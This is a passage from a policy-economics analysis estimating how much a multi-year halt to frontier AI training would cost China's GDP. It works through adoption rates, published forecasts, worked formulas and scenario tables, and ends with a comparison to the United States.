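Sheehan nevertheless disagrees with Ding's broader claim. He thinks China has done very well over the past 20 years at using new technology to move into more valuable kinds of production, and that the trouble now is mostly the state of the economy. He wonders whether China's technology boom in the 2010s was as much a result of the wider economic boom as a cause of it.

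Their disagreement affects how long China could keep gaining from existing models during a halt. That could be decades if Ding is right, but an economic recovery could shorten it considerably if Sheehan is right. A single year's low rate for large models fits both explanations, because either a weak economy or a lasting weakness in diffusion could produce it.

Even a high adoption rate might not show that the plan had worked. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for MERICS, Arcesati asks how to judge the plan's success. She sees a lot of hype in it, with poor local governments following the trend and many AI companies struggling to make a profit. She would rather measure output per worker in each industry than the number of robots installed. That is a better test, because officials can buy more robots without raising output. It would also be the right way to measure the loss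 from a halt, though economists would still have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changes productivity.

### What slow adoption means for a halt

At a rough estimate from official data, it would take about seven years for half of manufacturers to have large models. This assumes that the share grows by 5.5 percentage points a year, the rate at which AI of all kinds has been spreading through key scenarios. That rate is probably too slow, because adoption often speeds up once a few firms have shown that a technology pays. But even at twice that rate, most manufacturers would still have no large model three years into a halt.

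Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) lists the remaining obstacles as fragmented applications, high deployment costs and the supply of data, so the limits of frontier AI are not what holds these firms back today. In its earlier commentary on the 80%, the newspaper argued that adopting AI often does not require the most advanced technology. Because Global Times is a state newspaper, this is close to an admission that much of AI Plus could do without new frontier models for a while.

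Firms vary widely around this average, however. An online retailer or a software company may already use agents daily, and would feel the lack of a new model within months. In Sun's account, industries like these adopted AI first, so a halt would hurt them right away but barely affect the foundries. Even with a national adoption rate of 30%, or as low as 10%, a halt could therefore cause a substantial early loss if the adopters are large and productive.

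Slow adoption also weakens the main reassurance that supporters of a halt can offer Beijing, which is that China would still have years of gains to come from existing models. Those gains depend on cities with money for pilot projects, investors willing to back the firms that install AI, and state companies that use AI in their work, beyond announcing a chatbot. If these are missing, the gains won't arrive, with or without a halt. It would then be wrong to count them as something China would have left, or as a loss caused by the halt unless better models would have made adoption easier.

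## Estimating the loss: a worked calculation

Economists at the IMF, the Asian Development Bank and several private banks have estimated how much AI may add to China's economy. None of their estimates covers a halt to frontier training, so its cost has to be calculated from their components. The result depends heavily on whether an estimate already includes future improvements in models.

### What economists expect AI to add

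*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), calculates that AI will make China's output 3.5% larger after ten years in an optimistic case and 1.2% larger in a cautious one. The figures for the United States are 5.4% and 1.8%.

They start from earlier simulations for Britain, in which AI raises productivity by between 1.3% and 3.4% over ten years, and scale these results for other countries. The scaling uses the share of workers in jobs that are highly exposed to AI, and an index of how well each country's infrastructure, skills and rules prepare it for AI. If each sector counts in proportion to its share of GDP, exposure is about 41% in China and 66% in the United States. China scores 0.64 for preparedness and America 0.77. In the optimistic case this gives a rise of 4.3% in American productivity. Scaling from America to China in the same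 way gives roughly:

4.3% × (0.64 × 0.41) / (0.77 × 0.66) ≈ 2.2%

Output grows by more than this, partly because firms invest more when they become more productive.

Nothing in this calculation stands for the quality of the models. The results for American productivity, 1.5% in the cautious case and 4.3% in the optimistic one, lie between two other estimates that Cerutti and colleagues describe. Both multiply the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work where using it pays, the saving on labour, and labour's share of costs, which is about 0.57:

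- Daron Acemoglu: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%
- Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 6.8%

The second result is almost ten times the first, although the method is the same. Aghion and Bunel took their 40% saving from experiments published in 2023, so they were in effect modelling the spread of the tools of that time through the economy over ten years.

Banks tend to be more optimistic. Goldman Sachs' *What Advanced AI Means for China's Economic Outlook* puts the gain at 8% of China's GDP over ten years, compared with 15% for the United States. China's gain is smaller mainly because about half of its jobs are in farming, manufacturing and construction trades, compared with 19% in the United States. The bank's economists expect applications to mature and adoption in China to pass 30% by 2030, but they don't estimate how much of the gain would come from wider use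 and how much from better models.

The Asian Development Bank gives ranges for growth instead of output. Its *Your Questions Answered* (Fernando and Reyes, 2026) says AI could add 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points to growth in developing Asia in 2030, and 0.1 to 1.6 points in 2040. The ranges are wide because they reflect different assumptions about adoption. Better preparation could add up to another 0.4 points, with the largest potential gain in China. According to TechNode Global's summary of the bank's full report, China should gain more from AI than any other country in the group.

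There is little direct evidence to check these forecasts against. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, finds that industries relying on knowledge and skilled labour gained most from AI. However, it compares output in 2022 and 2023, when generative AI was very new.

The estimated loss depends heavily on whether the IMF's 3.5% gain for China already includes better models. Merali's experiment, extrapolated over ten years, implied that slightly more than half of AI's total gain would come from new models. If the 3.5% includes that share, a permanent halt would remove about 1.9% of GDP by the tenth year. If the 3.5% comes only from spreading existing models, a halt would instead remove the additional gain of about 4.1% that better models would have brought. The second reading better fits how Cerutti and colleagues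 built their estimate, but it relies heavily on one experiment with office workers.

### The basic sum

A simpler model makes it easier to see where the loss comes from:

annual gain = share of firms using AI × share of output exposed to AI × gain per user

The gain per user is how much more a firm produces in the part of its work that AI can affect. A halt freezes model quality, and therefore the gain per user, while adoption keeps rising.

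Suppose that adoption rises from 30% to 60% in three years, that 25% of output is exposed, and that the gain per user is 10%. Under a halt, the gain in the third year is:

0.60 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 1.5% of GDP

If new models would have raised the gain per user by 2 points a year, it would have reached 16%:

0.60 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 2.4% of GDP

The loss is therefore 0.2% of GDP in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.9% in the third.

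These inputs are illustrative, though some have support. The starting rate of 30% matches MIIT's figure for larger manufacturers, but the rise to 60% is much faster than recent growth in adoption. The exposed share lies between Acemoglu's 20% for America and the 41% implied by the IMF data. The 10% gain per user is a guess, because nobody has measured it across Chinese firms.

Merali's results suggest that 2 points a year is a reasonable assumption for office work, as long as firms use AI for the same tasks throughout. Merali found an 81% gain from using AI, and about 8% less time per task with a model one year newer. If AI helped with about an eighth of a firm's exposed work, the firm would get 10% more from that work. Three years of newer models would raise the 81% to about 132%, and the 10% to a little over 16%, which is about 2 points a year. If better models also let firms hand over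 new tasks, the figure is too low.

The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) projects a Chinese GDP of about 170 trillion yuan in 2029. If a halt began at the end of 2026, a 0.9% loss in 2029 would come to 1.5 trillion yuan, and the total loss from 2027 to 2029 would be about 2.6 trillion. The IMF expects China's economy to grow by 3.7% in 2029, so the loss that year would equal about three months' growth. Chinese officials told the IMF that they expect widespread use of AI to raise productivity growth significantly. They would probably notice this loss, but it would not cause a recession.

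The loss could easily be much smaller. If new models would have added only half a point a year, because firms struggled to turn better output into better products, the loss would be about 0.2% of GDP. The World Bank's *East Asia and Pacific Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) gives some support for a low figure. Its economists think that for most countries in the region, the main way to benefit from AI in the short term is to adopt and adapt existing technology, especially small tools. China may be an exception, since they also say that AI innovation in East Asia is shifting towards China and South Korea.

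A delay between a model's release and its use also postpones the loss. If firms use two-year-old models, they would keep upgrading for two years after the halt began, and the gain per user would rise to 14% before levelling off. The first loss, 0.3% of GDP, would then come in the third year.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation so far assumes that a halt doesn't change how many firms adopt AI. But better models might lead more firms to adopt it by making it cheaper or easier to install. *How and when will AI impact the economy* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates when AI will spread through China's economy by comparing the cost of using it for basic tasks with the wages people earn for them. By that method, anything that slows the fall in AI's cost also delays adoption.

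Suppose that 70% of firms would have used AI in the third year without a halt. The gain would then have been 2.8% of GDP, and the loss would rise from 0.9% to 1.3%. A halt could instead raise adoption, because some firms put off buying AI when they expect a much better version next year, and they would no longer have that reason to wait. If adoption were 65% with a halt and 60% without one, the loss would fall to just under 0.8%. The first effect is probably stronger, since high costs and difficult integration seem to hold back more Chinese firms than the hope of a better model does.

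Using averages understates the loss if AI adoption is highest where models improve fastest. Suppose new models would add nothing in half of the exposed quarter of the economy, including jobs like crack detection, and 4 points a year in the other half, including software and online services. The average improvement is still 2 points a year. But if 90% of firms in the fast-improving half use AI and only 30% in the other, a halt costs 1.35% of GDP in the third year, 50% more than the earlier estimate. This pattern seems likely in China, where online businesses adopted AI first.

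The table lists these cases and one more based on official data on large models. The added case starts from the 10.6% of manufacturers that use large models to change how they do business, adds 5.5 percentage points a year, and uses the IMF's exposure figure of 41%.

| Assumption changed | Gain in year three with a halt | Gain without a halt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
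| New models add half a point a year | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Firms use models two years old | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Large models only, with official adoption data and IMF exposure | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Better models would have raised adoption to 70% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Firms adopt AI most where models improve fastest | 1.5% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The last two rows could both be true, and the loss would then be larger than in either alone. Slow improvement and old models could also occur together, which would make the third-year loss less than 0.1%.

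The sum also leaves out company spending on AI. According to Yicai's opinion article *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* (2026), AI adds 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to China's growth in 2025 and 2026 through investment, growth in related industries and exports of AI products. Lu Ting, Nomura's chief China economist, agrees that AI helps growth but warns against overestimating its effect at this stage (Zhou, *AI Drives Economic Growth But Its Impact Is Limited*, 2026).

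A halt could reduce this spending at once. Goldman Sachs expects AI-related spending to reach nearly 1% of China's GDP a year. If a fifth of that went on training new frontier models, and that training stopped overnight, demand would fall by up to 0.2% of GDP, as much as the first year's loss in the basic calculation. Companies would probably move some of the money into inference, and some of it would have gone on imported equipment anyway. Chinese exporters could also lose sales if American companies built fewer data centres. The World Bank lists a slowdown in AI investment among the main risks to growth in the region. Most of this loss should fade as suppliers find other customers, but the loss from worse models would grow for as long as the halt lasted.

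### Temporary and permanent losses

China's losses after a halt ends may matter more than its losses during the halt. Suppose training stops for three years and then resumes, while adoption keeps rising by 10 points a year until it reaches 90%. Without a halt, the gain per user would have risen by 2 points a year throughout.

| What happens after the halt | Loss in year ten | Total loss over ten years, as a share of one year's GDP |
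|---|---|---|
| Models jump straight to where they would have been | None | 1.6% |
| Models improve at double speed until they catch up | None | 2.7% |
| Models improve at the old speed, and the gain per user can never exceed 20% | None | 5.2% |
| Models improve at the old speed, with no upper limit | 1.35% | 10.6% |

Developers might catch up quickly if chips kept getting better during the halt and researchers accumulated ideas they were not allowed to test at scale. A ban on research into algorithms would make catching up quickly less likely. Progress would also be slower if skilled researchers had left for other fields, or if the firms that adapt models for factories had closed.

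The third row shows that a loss can be temporary even if developers never make up the lost time. If there is a limit to what AI can add to a foundry's output, the foundry reaches that limit three years late and then loses nothing more. If there is no limit, the foundry stays three years behind permanently.

Something similar can happen when one country adopts AI later than another. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* that well-prepared advanced economies tend to adopt AI earlier and gain from it immediately, and that the resulting gaps between countries may be temporary but long-lasting. A worldwide halt, by contrast, would delay every country. China would not necessarily fall behind the others, but it could still take many years to reach the position it would have held without the halt.

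Lower investment could make the loss last longer. In the IMF's optimistic case, a productivity gain of about 2.2% eventually raises output by 3.5%. If investment responded in the same way to lost productivity, a lasting loss of 0.9% could grow to about 1.4% of GDP. A short halt would probably reduce investment much less, because firms would have no reason to cut investment they expected to pay off when training resumed.

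### If AI starts doing the research

The forgone improvement might rise above 2 points a year. If AI systems took over much of the work of building better ones, progress could speed up each year, and a halt would also prevent that speedup.

Suppose that without a halt, the yearly improvement would have doubled every year, from 2 points to 4, then 8, and so on. By the third year, the gain per user would have been 24%, and the loss from a halt would be 2.1% of GDP. By the fifth year, with 80% of firms using AI, the loss would be 12.4% of GDP, compared with 2% if improvement had stayed at 2 points a year. Even a 10% chance of this scenario would raise the expected loss in the fifth year from 2% to about 3%.

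There are good reasons to doubt the larger figures. Human review and laboratory tests would still limit how much firms gained from better models. Also, if an American company automated its research first and kept the results to itself, Chinese firms would have to wait for their own developers to catch up even without a halt, so a halt would cost them less. But AI that can do research could probably also do many jobs outside the exposed 25%, in which case the formula would understate the loss.

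The scenario with the largest forgone gain is also the one that most worries supporters of a halt. The calculation counts only what China would give up. To decide whether a halt was worthwhile, Beijing would have to compare that loss with the harm a halt might prevent, which could be far greater than 12% of GDP.

### The same sum for the United States

The United States has more to lose because more of its economy is work that AI can affect. In the IMF data, American exposure is about 1.6 times China's, so if 25% of China's output is exposed, about 40% of American output is. The comparison below uses the same adoption rate and gain per user for both countries.

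American developers would also lose revenue from models they could no longer build. The calculation includes only their foreign sales, because when an American company pays an American developer, the money stays in the country, and the gain per user already includes the benefit of the model. The table uses an illustrative figure of 0.3% of American GDP, or about $90 billion in an economy of roughly $30 trillion, for the extra amount foreign customers would have spent on new models in the third year. Chinese developers would lose foreign sales too, but the table excludes these because they are probably much smaller, as so many Chinese models are free to download.

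| Year three | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 60% | 60% |
| Output exposed | 25% | 40% |
| Gain from use with a halt | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Gain from use without a halt | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Developers' lost foreign revenue | Not counted | 0.3% |
| Total loss | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Relative to the size of its economy, China would lose about half as much as the United States. It would lose less if the agreement let its developers catch up with the best American models. Closing a one-year gap would add 2 points to the gain per user and reduce China's loss to 0.6%. If the gap is only three months, closing it would reduce the loss to about 0.8%.

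Robots could remove most of the difference between the two countries. Cerutti and colleagues measure exposure by counting employees, and they acknowledge that this may understate how much machines in China's factories benefit from AI. If better models for robots raised China's exposed share to 40% as well, its loss would be 1.4%, the same as America's excluding foreign revenue. China would lose that much only if the halt covered the models that control robots and Chinese factories were ready to use them.

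A government that cared only about its position relative to America might still welcome the halt. In the IMF data, China's economy is about 67% the size of America's. Given the gains in the table, and all else equal, that figure would be 66.3% after three years with a halt and 65.8% without one. The halt would leave China half a percentage point better off relative to America than it would otherwise be, but its economy would be 1.5 trillion yuan smaller that year.
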